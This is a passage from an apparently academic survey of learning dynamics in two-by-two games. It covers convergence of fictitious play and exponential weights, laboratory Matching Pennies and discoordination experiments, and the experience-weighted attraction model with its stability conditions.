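After a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ, one player can still gain by switching, and the size of the gain does not depend on δ. The strategies eventually converge in each game of the family, but no bound on the error after T rounds can hold for all two-by-two zero-sum games, because a small enough δ delays convergence beyond any given T.

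Cai and colleagues attribute the slow convergence to a failure to forget. Log odds have no upper limit, so they keep growing in favor of strategy 1 long after its probability has practically reached 1. Optimistic gradient ascent updates the probability itself, which stops at 1 and can start falling as soon as the payoffs turn against strategy 1. The method's error after T rounds is at most of order 1/√T in every zero-sum game, with a constant that depends only on the number of strategies and the size of the payoffs.

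Lazarsfeld and colleagues later traced the slowness to how little the energy falls in some states. Under optimistic exponential weights with small steps, the energy falls in each round by an amount proportional to η² times the variance of each player's payoffs under that player's own mixture. Row's variance is x(1 − x) times the squared difference between the two strategies' payoffs. A player who almost always plays one strategy has almost no variance, so the energy hardly falls even if the players are far from equilibrium. The nearer the equilibrium is to a corner of the square, the longer the players spend in such states.

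For two-by-two zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium and an even start, Cai and colleagues showed in 2025 that the amount players could gain by switching in the best of the T rounds, rather than the last, shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/6). Lazarsfeld and colleagues improved this rate to almost 1/√T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first bound is 0.1 after a million rounds and the second is 0.001.

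They also proved that closeness in payoffs does not guarantee closeness in strategies. For any T, there is a two-by-two game in which the players' total variation distance from equilibrium, here the sum of how far each player's probability is from its equilibrium value, is at least 1/3 in each of the first T rounds. The game above suggests how this can happen, since Column can be far from 0.495 and still gain almost nothing by changing strategy.

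### Whether convergent averages count as learning

James Jordan objected in 1993 that the convergence theorems for fictitious play concern what players expect, not what they do or earn, and Fudenberg and Kreps raised a similar objection that year. In the run of fictitious play above, each player believes after 5,050 rounds that the other is tossing an almost fair coin. But if Row had copied Column's previous move each round, and Column's moves had stayed the same, Row would have won about 5,000 of those rounds instead of 2,550. The players' beliefs capture how often the opponent makes each move but not the order of the moves, so they miss streaks that keep getting longer.

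Bailey and Piliouras make the same complaint about exponential weights, contrasting the outward spiral with the usual description of such rules as "converging to equilibrium". They argue that if equilibria do predict behaviour in zero-sum games, people must be using rules designed to seek equilibrium and not merely trying to raise their payoffs.

The earnings part of the objection depends on the class of the game. In the coordination games described earlier, fictitious players can fail to coordinate in every round and get nothing while their beliefs converge. This can't happen in Matching Pennies, because both players' regret per round goes to zero, which forces their average payoffs towards the equilibrium payoff of zero. *Belief Affirming* (1997) studies when fictitious players earn as much as their beliefs lead them to expect. Two fictitious players in a zero-sum game do so in the long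 run.

Fictitious play has no such protection against an opponent who uses a different rule. It is predictable, so an opponent who knows the rule and the history can win every round of Matching Pennies, and the player's regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Exponential weights with suitably small steps limits regret against any opponent.

The objection doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to calculate an equilibrium, as Brown did, because the averages give the answer regardless of the moves along the way. It matters more when explaining why people would play an equilibrium.

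Fudenberg and Kreps answered their own objection by perturbing the payoffs. The probabilities of their players' choices in each round converge, even though the players do not deliberately choose a mixture, which would be odd for someone who is indifferent. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (Swenson, Kar and Xavier, 2015) treats round-by-round convergence as the stronger kind of learning and adapts fictitious play to achieve it.

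*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* gives a general recipe for such adaptations. Each player runs a learning rule privately and in each round plays the average of the rule's strategies so far. The opponent can recover the private strategies from these averages. If Column plays Heads with probability 0.60 in round 3 and 0.55 in round 4, the private strategy for round 4 was 4 × 0.55 − 3 × 0.60 = 0.40. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, Row can do the same subtraction on payoffs and feed the result to the private rule without ever seeing Column's strategy. With optimistic exponential weights as the private rule, the strategies played in round T are within order 1/T of equilibrium, even in the slow games of Cai and colleagues.

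The recipe makes the gap between averages and strategies look less fundamental, but it does little to defend the older theorems as accounts of behaviour. It works only if both players follow it and each knows the expected payoffs of all strategies in every round. If the players see only the payoff of the move they made, the guaranteed error shrinks only like T^(−1/5).

*Conditional Universal Consistency* studies players who sort past rounds into categories, for example by what happened in the round before, and run a randomised version of fictitious play within each category. Such a player does almost as well as someone who knows how often the opponent chooses each move in each category. Even though these players can notice cycles, the cycles can persist if all the players sort the rounds in the same way. In an example where they sort them differently, play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

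## Discoordination games in the laboratory

The learning rules in the last section all predict that play in a discoordination game circles the mixed equilibrium, but they differ on whether it settles there. Most experimenters have recorded only how often people choose each strategy. A player who has settled on a mixture and one who is still circling it can choose each strategy equally often, so these data are better for measuring how far people's average play is from the equilibrium than for testing whether play settles.

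### Matching Pennies with and without information

In *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, Mookherjee and Sopher (1994) had two groups of ten pairs play matching pennies repeatedly. Only one group saw their opponents' past choices and payoffs. In the other group, players' past experience with each choice affected what they chose next. The informed players' choices were considerably closer to independent draws from a fixed mixture. This fits poorly with the prediction that play cycles, because players who see their opponent's moves are best placed to respond to them.

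Matching Pennies is a poor test of the equilibrium because almost any theory predicts an even mixture there, including the theory that people choose without thinking.

### A player's own payoffs

In 1995 Jack Ochs published an experiment that varied one payoff, X, in an otherwise ordinary game:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

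Each player's equilibrium mixture depends only on the other's payoffs, so changing X, one of Row's payoffs, should affect only Column's play. If X rises from 1 to 9, Row should keep playing each strategy half the time, while Column should play strategy 1 in 10 per cent of rounds instead of 50.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, summarise results for games with X set to 1, 4 and 9. Sixteen subjects played each game, eight in each role, with random matching. Row played strategy 1 more often when X was higher, which economists call an own-payoff effect.

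A little noise in people's choices is enough to make Row play strategy 1 more than half the time. Suppose X is 9 and Row mixes evenly. Column then has no reason to hold strategy 1 down to 10 per cent, and might drift up to 20. At 20 per cent, Row earns 1.8 on average from strategy 1 and 0.8 from strategy 2, so Row shifts towards strategy 1. That shift gives Column a reason to avoid strategy 1. The two pressures balance at a point where Row still favours strategy 1.

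Quantal response equilibrium makes this precise by requiring each player's frequencies to be a noisy best response to the other's, as at the resting point of smoothed fictitious play. Goeree and colleagues estimated a noise level of 0.66 from Ochs's data. Solving the equations at that level gives:

| X | Nash equilibrium: Row, Column play 1 | With noise: Row, Column play 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
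| 4 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.73, 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.89, 0.24 |

Ochs's subjects moved in this direction, but Row moved less than the noisy model predicts. Goeree and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. By their estimates, a prize of 9 is worth only about 3.5 times as much to a player as a prize of 1.

Goeree and colleagues tested this explanation with a game in which each player had a safe strategy, paying 160 or 200, and a risky one, paying 10 or 370. Six groups of 10 to 12 subjects played ten rounds with random matching. At the Nash equilibrium, Column plays the risky strategy 53 per cent of the time, and they prove that noise alone cannot bring that share below 50 per cent. Subjects in the Column role chose it 35 per cent of the time, and less than half the time in all six groups.

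Goeree and colleagues' estimates of risk aversion were nearly identical in three sets of experiments (0.42, 0.43 and 0.44), which is good evidence that they measure something stable. It is less clear that they measure attitudes to risk, because Ochs paid in lottery tickets, which in theory should make players risk-neutral. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets did not.

A model with noise alone predicts that behaviour changes when all payoffs grow, even though the Nash equilibrium does not. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, found little support for this and fit the data significantly better by letting players differ from one another.

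### Reinforcement learning as a predictor

If people's average play differs from the equilibrium, a model of how they learn might predict it better. In *Predicting How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) tested this on a new experiment of their own and on every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. In their simplest model, each payoff adds to the score of the strategy that earned it, and players choose each strategy with probability proportional to its score. The players need not know that they have an opponent. The model has one free parameter, and Erev and Roth report that it robustly outperformed equilibrium.

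Sarin and Vahid (1999) list the prediction errors game by game. Over all twelve data sets, the typical error was about 19 percentage points for equilibrium and 10 for reinforcement learning. But five of the twelve follow a design that Suppes and Atkinson published in 1960, and players in four of those five earned no money. In these five games, the typical error was about 26 points for equilibrium and about 5 for reinforcement learning.

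Four other data sets come from two-by-two games. Three are from Ochs, and the fourth is from a 1965 experiment in which nine pairs played 200 rounds. In all four, equilibrium was slightly closer to the observed play than the one-parameter model was. A reinforcement learning model with forgetting and experimentation was closer than equilibrium in three of them. So the one-parameter model's large advantage depends on which games experimenters chose.

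To avoid this problem, *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (Erev, Roth and colleagues, 2007) used 40 constant-sum games drawn at random from those with a unique mixed equilibrium. Players kept the same partner for 500 rounds, and each round's choices set the probability of winning four cents. Each of 30 games had one pair of players, and each of the other ten had nine pairs.

They then worked out how many other pairs one would have to watch to predict a new pair's frequencies as well as a theory does. The number was less than one for equilibrium over all 500 rounds, and between one and two for the last 100. It was just over 37 for reinforcement learning in the first 100 rounds. In the last 100 rounds, it was more than ten for every alternative to equilibrium, including a version of fictitious play.

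Some individual pairs neither mixed nor cycled. In four of the 30 single-pair games, each player kept to a single strategy for the last 100 rounds. One of these pairs had done so for nearly 400 rounds. No pure outcome is an equilibrium in these games, so one player in each of these pairs would have won more often by switching.

| Game | Chance of winning for the player who could gain | After that player switches | After the opponent's best reply |
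|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 67% | 80% | 62% |
| 21 | 69% | 78% | 43% |
| 23 | 78% | 96% | 27% |
| 25 | 39% | 50% | 0% |

In all four games, the gain would have lasted only until the opponent responded, after which the player would have been worse off than before. Such caution makes sense with a fixed partner, much like cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but these players could have done better. In game 13, the player could have guaranteed a 75 per cent chance by mixing.

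### Twelve games and five concepts

Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, ran the largest of these experiments. At the University of Bonn, 864 students played in 108 groups of four Rows and four Columns, and were randomly rematched within their group in each of 200 rounds. Each student played only one of twelve games. Twelve groups played each of the six constant-sum games, and six groups played each of the six non-constant-sum games.

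The games suit the A, B, C and D framework unusually well. A is 11/4 and C is −11/4 in all twelve, so only the position of the mixed equilibrium varies. Each non-constant-sum game also has the same A, B, C and D as one of the constant-sum games, so the four learning rules introduced earlier predict the same behaviour in both. People's behaviour was close to this prediction, with average choice frequencies in paired games differing by at most 0.08, apart from one difference of 0.13.

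The own-payoff effect appears here too. Between some games, only one player's payoff differences change. According to the equilibrium formula, that player should play strategy 1 equally often in both games. In each row of the table, strategy 1 becomes more attractive to the player named.

| Whose incentives change | Equilibrium frequency of strategy 1 | Observed, constant-sum games | Observed, other games |
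|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 0.36 in both | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.37 → 0.33 |
| Column | 0.91 in both | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.56 → 0.83 |
| Column | 0.73 in both | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.65 |

Five of the six comparisons go in the direction that players' own payoffs suggest. Differences between groups could account for both the exception, in the first row, and the small rise to its left.

Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium with quantal response equilibrium and three other predictions of how often players choose each strategy. In action-sampling equilibrium, players best-respond to a sample of seven of the opponent's choices. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, they compare six past payoffs from each strategy. Impulse balance equilibrium assumes that players are drawn towards a strategy when it would have earned them more than the one they chose, that these pulls balance across the two strategies, and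 that losses count double. Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and Nash, though the difference between the first two was not significant.

Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, found and corrected errors in the calculations. Nash equilibrium still fitted clearly worst, but the other four concepts then did about equally well. They also reanalysed older experiments and found that quantal response equilibrium and the two sampling concepts beat impulse balance once these three also allowed for loss aversion. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), replying under the same title, accepted the corrections but still concluded that the two sampling concepts do better than quantal response equilibrium.

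The precision of quantal response, the inverse of its noise, matters a great deal to that dispute. The 2008 paper set it at 8.84 for all games. In the first game, this gives frequencies of 0.07 for Row and 0.88 for Column, close to the Nash values of 0.09 and 0.91. The observed frequencies were 0.08 and 0.69. A precision of 1 would have given 0.04 and 0.63.

All five concepts predict averages, and Selten and Chmura say that they do not assume a player uses the same mixture throughout. Their data suggest that the players in a game did not all use the same fixed mixture. If they had, and had drawn from it independently, a group's frequency over its 800 choices in one role would typically have been within 0.02 of the average. The variance between groups was 4 to 34 times as large as independent draws would produce. Either the players differed from each other or their choices depended on earlier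 rounds, and the averages do not show which.

### Measured rotation

The order of the choices carries more information. In *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2 × 2 games*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2012) followed each group in Selten and Chmura's data round by round. With four players on each side, the shares playing strategy 1 form a point on a five-by-five grid. They drew a line from the equilibrium to an edge of the grid and counted each crossing as +1 in one direction and −1 in the other, so the sum is the net number of laps around the equilibrium. *Evolutionary Rotation in Switching Incentive Zero-Sum Games* (2012) sets up the same kind of measurement for two populations of six.

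This count distinguishes rotation from play with fixed mixed strategies. If players draw their actions independently from such strategies, any sequence of rounds is as likely as its reverse, so the net number of laps averages zero.

The replicator formula derived earlier, λ² = 16AC · x*(1 − x*) · y*(1 − y*), also predicts how fast play circles the equilibrium. Because AC is the same in all twelve games, play should circle slowly when the equilibrium is near a corner and quickly when it is near the centre. The table gives net laps in 200 rounds, all in the predicted direction.

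| Equilibrium (Row, Column) | Replicator prediction | Constant-sum game | Other game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09, 0.91 | 29 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.27, 0.91 | 45 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.18, 0.73 | 60 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.36, 0.82 | 65 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 0.36, 0.73 | 75 | 8.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.45, 0.64 | 84 | 10.1 | 9.0 |

The rotation was statistically significant in every game except one, which only six groups had played. The predicted speeds are in nearly the right order but 6 to 22 times too high. This matters little, because treating one round as one unit of time is arbitrary. Adjusted replicator dynamics, which divide growth rates by the average payoff, leave no free choice of time unit and predict between one and two and a half times the observed number of laps.

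Xu and colleagues also found no significant change in the size of the cycles between the first and second hundred rounds, which they took as support for closed loops. This evidence is weak. A gradual inward spiral would be hard to detect, because crossings in opposite directions cancel in their measure of size and a small group moves in steps of a quarter of the square's side. The adjusted dynamics fitted the speeds slightly better, and they are the version in which Hofbauer showed that play eventually converges to the mixed equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

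Learners can rotate around an equilibrium forever even if their learning rule pulls them towards it. Suppose that each round turns play by 18 degrees around the equilibrium and closes a tenth of the remaining distance. Without randomness, one lap of 20 rounds would bring play to 12 per cent of its original distance from the equilibrium. But when eight people choose partly at random, their choices keep pushing play away, so it never settles and keeps turning at about the same speed. Net rotation therefore rules out independent draws from a fixed mixture, but not a learning rule that would converge without randomness.

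### The correlation prediction

In their 2017 draft, Pangallo and colleagues proposed another way to tell the two apart, using one player's sequence of choices. They simulated two learners who forget a fifth of their past experience each round and see only each other's actual moves. When the learners responded strongly to payoffs, play kept cycling, and the correlation between a player's choices faded slowly as the gap between rounds grew. When they responded a tenth as strongly, play settled near a fixed mixture and the correlation vanished at once.

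Mookherjee and Sopher's informed players look more like the second case, and the rotation in Selten and Chmura's groups implies at least some dependence between rounds. Neither result tests the prediction directly. The prediction concerns one player's choices against one opponent, but Xu and colleagues measured populations whose members met new opponents each round.

Slowly fading correlation between a player's choices would not prove cycling, because habit can also produce it. A player who ignores the opponent and repeats their own last move 80 per cent of the time has a correlation of 0.6 between successive choices, 0.36 between choices two rounds apart and 0.22 three rounds apart.

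Play can follow a cycle even when successive choices are uncorrelated. Under best-response dynamics in Matching Pennies, each player repeats a cycle of two Heads followed by two Tails. A Heads is then followed by Heads as often as by Tails, so the correlation between successive choices is zero. The correlation is −1 between choices two rounds apart and 1 between choices four rounds apart, but an experimenter who checked only successive rounds would mistake the cycle for random play.

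Comparing the two players' sequences avoids both mistakes. If they are cycling, Row's choice should tend to match Column's previous one, and Column's should tend to differ from Row's previous one. Two people with independent habits would show neither pattern. The 500-round games that Erev and colleagues ran with fixed partners are long enough for this test. Selten and Chmura's replication data are public, so anyone can run the population version.

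## How memory, noise and ignored payoffs change the outcome

Most people probably remember more than the last round but less than the whole history, and they react to payoffs without always choosing the best strategy. Best-response dynamics, fictitious play and replicator dynamics are extreme cases that don't describe such players. Experience-weighted attraction (EWA) is a family of learning rules that includes all three, along with reinforcement learning and the rules in between. Some of these rules remove an equilibrium from a coordination game, sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma or stop the circling in Matching Pennies.

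### The EWA rule

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, gave each strategy an attraction, a score that changes with the payoffs the strategy brings. Each player also has a level of experience, N, which determines how much a new payoff counts. In the notation of Pangallo and colleagues, the two change in round t as follows:

N(t) = (1 − α)(1 − κ)N(t − 1) + 1

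Qᵢ(t) = [(1 − α)N(t − 1)Qᵢ(t − 1) + wᵢuᵢ(t)]/N(t).

Here uᵢ(t) is what strategy i paid, or would have paid, against the opponent's move. The weight wᵢ is 1 for the strategy the player used and δ for the other. Row then plays strategy 1 with probability

exp(βQ₁)/[exp(βQ₁) + exp(βQ₂)].

The rule has four parameters:

- α is memory loss. At 0 a player remembers every round equally, and at 1 only the latest.
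- β is payoff sensitivity. At 0 a player chooses at random, and as it grows without limit the player always picks the strategy with the higher attraction.
- κ sets how fast a player discounts experience. At 1 attractions add up past payoffs, and at 0 they average them.
- δ is the weight on forgone payoffs, those of the strategy the player did not use.

Suppose Row starts the Prisoner's Dilemma with no attraction to either strategy, κ and β are both 1, and both players cooperate. Row's attraction to cooperating becomes 3. Defecting would have paid 5, so Row's attraction to defecting becomes 5δ. Row then cooperates in the next round with probability 0.12 if δ = 1, 0.62 if δ = 0.5, and 0.95 if Row ignores forgone payoffs (δ = 0).

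Camerer and Ho fitted EWA to part of three sets of experimental data and used it to predict the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, and those of α were between 0 and 0.2. Their estimates of κ, which describes the discounting of experience, ranged from 0 to 1. EWA generally beat both reinforcement learning and belief learning, the group of rules that includes fictitious play, although belief learning did better in some constant-sum games.

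Particular values of the parameters give the familiar rules:

| Rule | α | κ | δ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response dynamics | 1 | any | 1 | infinite |
| Fictitious play | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Weighted fictitious play | between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| Smoothed fictitious play | 0 | 0 | 1 | finite |
| Exponential weights with step size η | 0 | 1 | 1 | η |
| Replicator dynamics | 0 | above 0 | 1 | approaches 0 |
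| Reinforcement learning | any | any | 0 | any |

### Where learners come to rest

Except when α and κ are both 0, experience soon approaches a constant. If players also give forgone payoffs full weight, the whole rule reduces to one line for Row's log odds L of playing strategy 1:

L(t+1) = (1 − α)L(t) + β̃ × (Row's advantage from strategy 1),

where β̃ = β[1 − (1 − α)(1 − κ)]. This effective sensitivity equals β when κ = 1 and αβ when κ = 0. Payoffs push the log odds towards the better strategy, while forgetting pulls them back towards zero, which is an even mix. The two balance where

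L = (β̃/α) × (Row's advantage from strategy 1).

In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium, a noisy equilibrium in which both players satisfy a condition of this kind, with the precision in place of β̃/α. Learners with δ = 1 can therefore rest only at such an equilibrium with precision β̃/α. This precision is β/α if attractions add up payoffs and β if they average them, so forgetting moves the resting point only when κ is above 0.

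The table gives the stable resting points of the four example games when learners change strategy gradually. Whether the resting point in Matching Pennies is stable depends on more than the precision, as explained below.

| Precision | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate | Stag Hunt: stag | Hawk-Dove: hawk | Matching Pennies: Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
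| 10 | almost 0 | almost 1 or almost 0 | almost 1 for one player, almost 0 for the other | 0.50 |

At a precision (β) of 0.1, players choose almost at random in every game, so it would be hard to tell the game's class from their choices. Doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling β, so weak incentives make the classes hard to tell apart, as strong forgetting does.

### How an equilibrium disappears

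Two stag hunters keep hunting stag at a precision of 10, but at a precision of 1 they give it up even if they start out almost certain to hunt it. The change happens at a precision of about 3.6.

To see why, suppose both hunt stag with probability x. The advantage of stag is then 4x − 3, so with precision r the resting points satisfy

x = 1/[1 + exp(−r(4x − 3))].

The right-hand side, plotted against x, is an S-shaped curve, and learners can stay at any point where it crosses the diagonal. A steep curve crosses the diagonal three times. The outer crossings are stable, and the middle one is the saddle between their basins of attraction. As r falls, the curve flattens, which moves the top crossing down and the middle one up.

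| Precision r | Stable point near stag | Saddle | Stable point near hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.78 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.87 | almost 0 |
| 3.59 | 0.92 | 0.92 | almost 0 |
| 3 | none | none | 0.0001 |

At 3.59 the two upper points meet in a fold bifurcation, and below 3.59 the curve no longer reaches the diagonal there. If two hunters with α = 1 and β = 3, who remember only the last round, both start almost certain to hunt stag, the advantage of stag is 1. That gives log odds of only 3, or a probability of 0.95. Against a partner at 0.95, the advantage is 0.81, which gives a probability of 0.92. The probability then falls to 0.88, 0.83, 0.73, 0.44 and 0.02 in the following rounds.

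Pangallo and colleagues present this as a way out of an inefficient equilibrium. In an example from their 2017 draft, both players get 6 at (1,1), 1 at (2,2) and 0 if they mismatch. With β/α = 1, only the resting point near (1,1) exists, so players can't get stuck at the worse equilibrium. But in the Stag Hunt, the better equilibrium disappears, because these learners respond only to A, B, C and D, not to which equilibrium pays more.

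In a symmetric coordination game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that survives. Strategy 1 has an advantage of 2B against an opponent who mixes evenly, so the S-shaped curve always crosses the diagonal on the side of the risk-dominant strategy. The inefficient equilibrium disappears only if the efficient one is also risk-dominant, as in the example with 6 and 1. Models with rare mistakes select the same equilibrium because the population eventually leaves the other one, which still exists in those models.

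Neither pure equilibrium is risk-dominant in a symmetric anticoordination game, so both disappear at the same precision. In Hawk-Dove with a precision of 3, one player plays hawk with probability 0.93 and the other with probability 0.07. As the precision falls to 2, both probabilities approach 1/2. Below 2, two separate learners stay at the even mix, which is a saddle under replicator dynamics.

Randomness in the moves does not help much once players are near an equilibrium. In the 2017 draft, Pangallo and colleagues also simulated players who see only one move by the opponent in each round. Luck led these players to the better equilibrium only if it came in the first few rounds. Later, each player almost always repeated the same move, and an occasional different one barely changed the large attractions.

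### Cooperation when players ignore forgone payoffs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who gives forgone payoffs full weight always learns to defect. Players who give them a smaller weight δ and never forget (α = 0, with κ above 0) can learn to cooperate if δ is small enough. Each round of mutual cooperation raises the attraction to cooperating in proportion to 3, the reward, and the attraction to defecting in proportion to 5δ, where 5 is the temptation. Cooperation therefore reinforces itself if 3 > 5δ, or δ < 3/5. In general, if both payoffs are positive, mutual cooperation is stable when δ is below the reward divided by the temptation.

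Mutual defection is stable for every δ, because it pays 1 while cooperating against a defector would have paid 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma then has two stable outcomes, like a coordination game, and the starting point decides between them. Suppose both players start at the same probability of cooperating, x, and meet so often between updates that each responds to average payoffs. The log odds of cooperating rise if

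[δ + (1 − δ)x] × 3x > [δ + (1 − δ)(1 − x)] × (1 + 4x).

The factors in square brackets are the average weights on the payoffs of cooperating and defecting.

| Weight on forgone payoffs, δ | Players learn to cooperate if both start above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 or more | never |

Camerer and Ho's typical estimate of δ, 0.5, is below 3/5. A little forgetting does not destroy this kind of cooperation. When δ = 0.5, α = 0.1, and β and κ are both 1, there is still a stable point where each player cooperates with probability 0.99.

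The result depends on where the payoff scale starts. If we add 10 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best responses and the class stay the same, but the threshold for δ rises from 3/5 to 13/15. If we instead subtract 3 from the original payoffs, mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 0 and is unstable for every δ above 0. A payoff reinforces a strategy only if it is positive, so the model needs to specify what people treat as zero.

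The same effect can stop the circling in a discoordination game. In Matching Pennies the loser gets −1, which makes the losing strategy less attractive. Adding 2 to each payoff gives the winner 3 and the loser 1. If both players have δ below 1/3 and forget nothing, all four pure outcomes are then stable, even though one player loses every round. In another discoordination game, Pangallo and colleagues found stable resting points, none of them the Nash equilibrium, that moved around the square as δ rose and disappeared above 0.82.

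Ignored payoffs might also explain why both players in four pairs in Erev and colleagues' experiment kept to one strategy for the last 100 rounds. If a player's chance of winning counts as the payoff, the player who could have gained by switching would stay put if δ were below a threshold of 0.78 to 0.88, depending on the game. But this explanation is too broad, because players with δ around 0.5 and good memories could get stuck in the same way in many of the 30 games, and both players settled on one strategy in only four.

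### Stochastic collusion

The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache had already found cooperation of this kind in 2002 and called it stochastic collusion. Flache and Macy (2002) showed that two well-known reinforcement models predict it. In such models, the players cooperate several times in a row by chance rather than by plan, and each success makes the next more likely.

One of these models, by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, compares payoffs with an aspiration level instead of zero. A player becomes more likely to repeat a move if its payoff was above the aspiration level, and less likely if it was below. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008) replicated Macy and Flache's simulations using a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating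 with a defector. The aspiration level is 2, so mutual cooperation satisfies both players and mutual defection satisfies neither.

With a learning rate of 0.5, each round of mutual cooperation cuts each player's probability of defecting by a quarter. If both players cooperate with probability 0.9, one such round raises it to 0.925. If one of them defects instead, both probabilities fall to 0.45, because the victim learns not to cooperate and the defector learns to keep defecting. Starting from 0.9, the chance that neither player ever defects is still about 44 per cent, because each cooperative round makes defection in the next one less likely.

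On average, the probabilities of cooperating move towards 0.37, not towards 1. They leave that region only after an unusually long run of mutual cooperation, and how soon this happens depends on the learning rate. In Izquierdo and colleagues' simulations with a rate of 0.5, nearly all pairs were almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a rate of 1/16, the pairs were still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. In theory these pairs will also cooperate eventually, but that takes too many rounds for the prediction to be much use in describing how people behave.

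Mistakes also weaken stochastic collusion. If players choose the wrong move once in 1,000 times, a defection eventually breaks any run of cooperation. Fast learners soon recover, while slower ones usually need many rounds. With an aspiration of 0.5, mutual defection satisfies both players, as mutual cooperation does. Without mistakes, pairs that start with a 0.9 probability of cooperating then end in mutual cooperation about 70 per cent of the time. With occasional mistakes, simulations suggest that only mutual defection lasts, because one mistaken defection can end mutual cooperation, while mutual defection ends only if both players cooperate in the same round.

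People's behaviour in repeated games fits stochastic collusion poorly. Embrey and colleagues' subjects cooperated early in a game and defected in the last round, whereas a player who only repeats moves that earned high payoffs would not treat the last round differently. Izquierdo and colleagues report that most reinforcement models fitted to experiments failed to predict how many people learn to cooperate. They also report that Erev and Roth fixed this in 2001 by letting players learn about plans such as Tit for Tat instead of single moves.

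Stochastic collusion may describe simple algorithms better. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), learning algorithms make correlated errors in estimating payoffs, so they often cooperate and defect together in cycles of random length. The paper applies this to algorithms that set prices, where cooperation means keeping prices high. The effect disappears if the algorithms explore carefully or calculate the payoffs their unused strategies would have given, as in EWA with δ = 1.

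### Why longer memory can steady play or unsettle it

When fictitious players with perfect memory play Matching Pennies, their average play approaches the equilibrium, but it does not if they forget. Under replicator dynamics, play circles forever with perfect memory, and a little forgetting makes it converge. Pangallo and colleagues showed that the parameter κ accounts for the difference.

Let p and q be small deviations of Row's and Column's log odds from zero, with δ = 1. In Matching Pennies with stakes of A coins, one round gives

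p(t+1) = (1 − α)p(t) + β̃A·q(t)

q(t+1) = (1 − α)q(t) − β̃A·p(t).

Squaring and adding shows that each round multiplies p² + q² by (1 − α)² + (β̃A)². Forgetting shrinks the first term, and a strong response to payoffs enlarges the second. The centre is stable if the sum is below 1. If κ = 1, the condition is

β|A|/√(2α − α²) ≤ 1,

where equality marks the boundary. With α = β = 0.8, the boundary is at |A| = 1.22. Players who bet one coin get 18 per cent closer to the centre each round, while those who bet 1.25 coins move 2 per cent further away at first.

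If κ = 0, β̃ is αβ, and the condition becomes

αβ|A|/√(2α − α²) ≤ 1.

The table gives the highest payoff sensitivity β at which the centre is stable for stakes of one coin.

| Memory loss α | κ = 1 | κ = 0.25 | κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 1.51 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When κ = 0, attractions are averages, and a new payoff has weight α. A player with a long memory (small α) therefore changes strategy slowly and does not overshoot. When κ = 1, attractions are sums, and a new payoff has its full effect regardless of memory length. A long memory then only preserves old attractions, which make the player overshoot the centre.

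For values in between, the centre is most stable when α = κ. For example, if κ = 0.25, a player with β = 1.45 settles when α = 0.25 but not when α is 0.1 or 0.5, so making memory either longer or shorter can start the circling.

In Camerer and Ho's estimates, α is between 0 and 0.2, but κ varies over its whole range. At α = 0.1, the highest stable sensitivity is ten times as large for κ = 0 as for κ = 1. EWA's prediction of whether people settle or circle therefore depends heavily on κ, the parameter whose estimates vary most across experiments.

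The conditions also reproduce the earlier results. When κ = 0 and α approaches 0, the centre is stable for every β, as in the theorems for fictitious play and its smoothed version. When κ = 1 and α = 0, the centre is unstable for every positive β, as under exponential weights. If α and β both shrink to zero in a fixed ratio, the limit is a version of replicator dynamics with finite memory, which always converges to the quantal response equilibrium with precision β/α. That equilibrium can be far from the Nash equilibrium if the game is less symmetric than Matching Pennies.

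Learners can approach a stable centre slowly. When κ = 0, β = 1 and α = 0.01, they need about 69 rounds to halve their distance from it.

### Cycles and chaos

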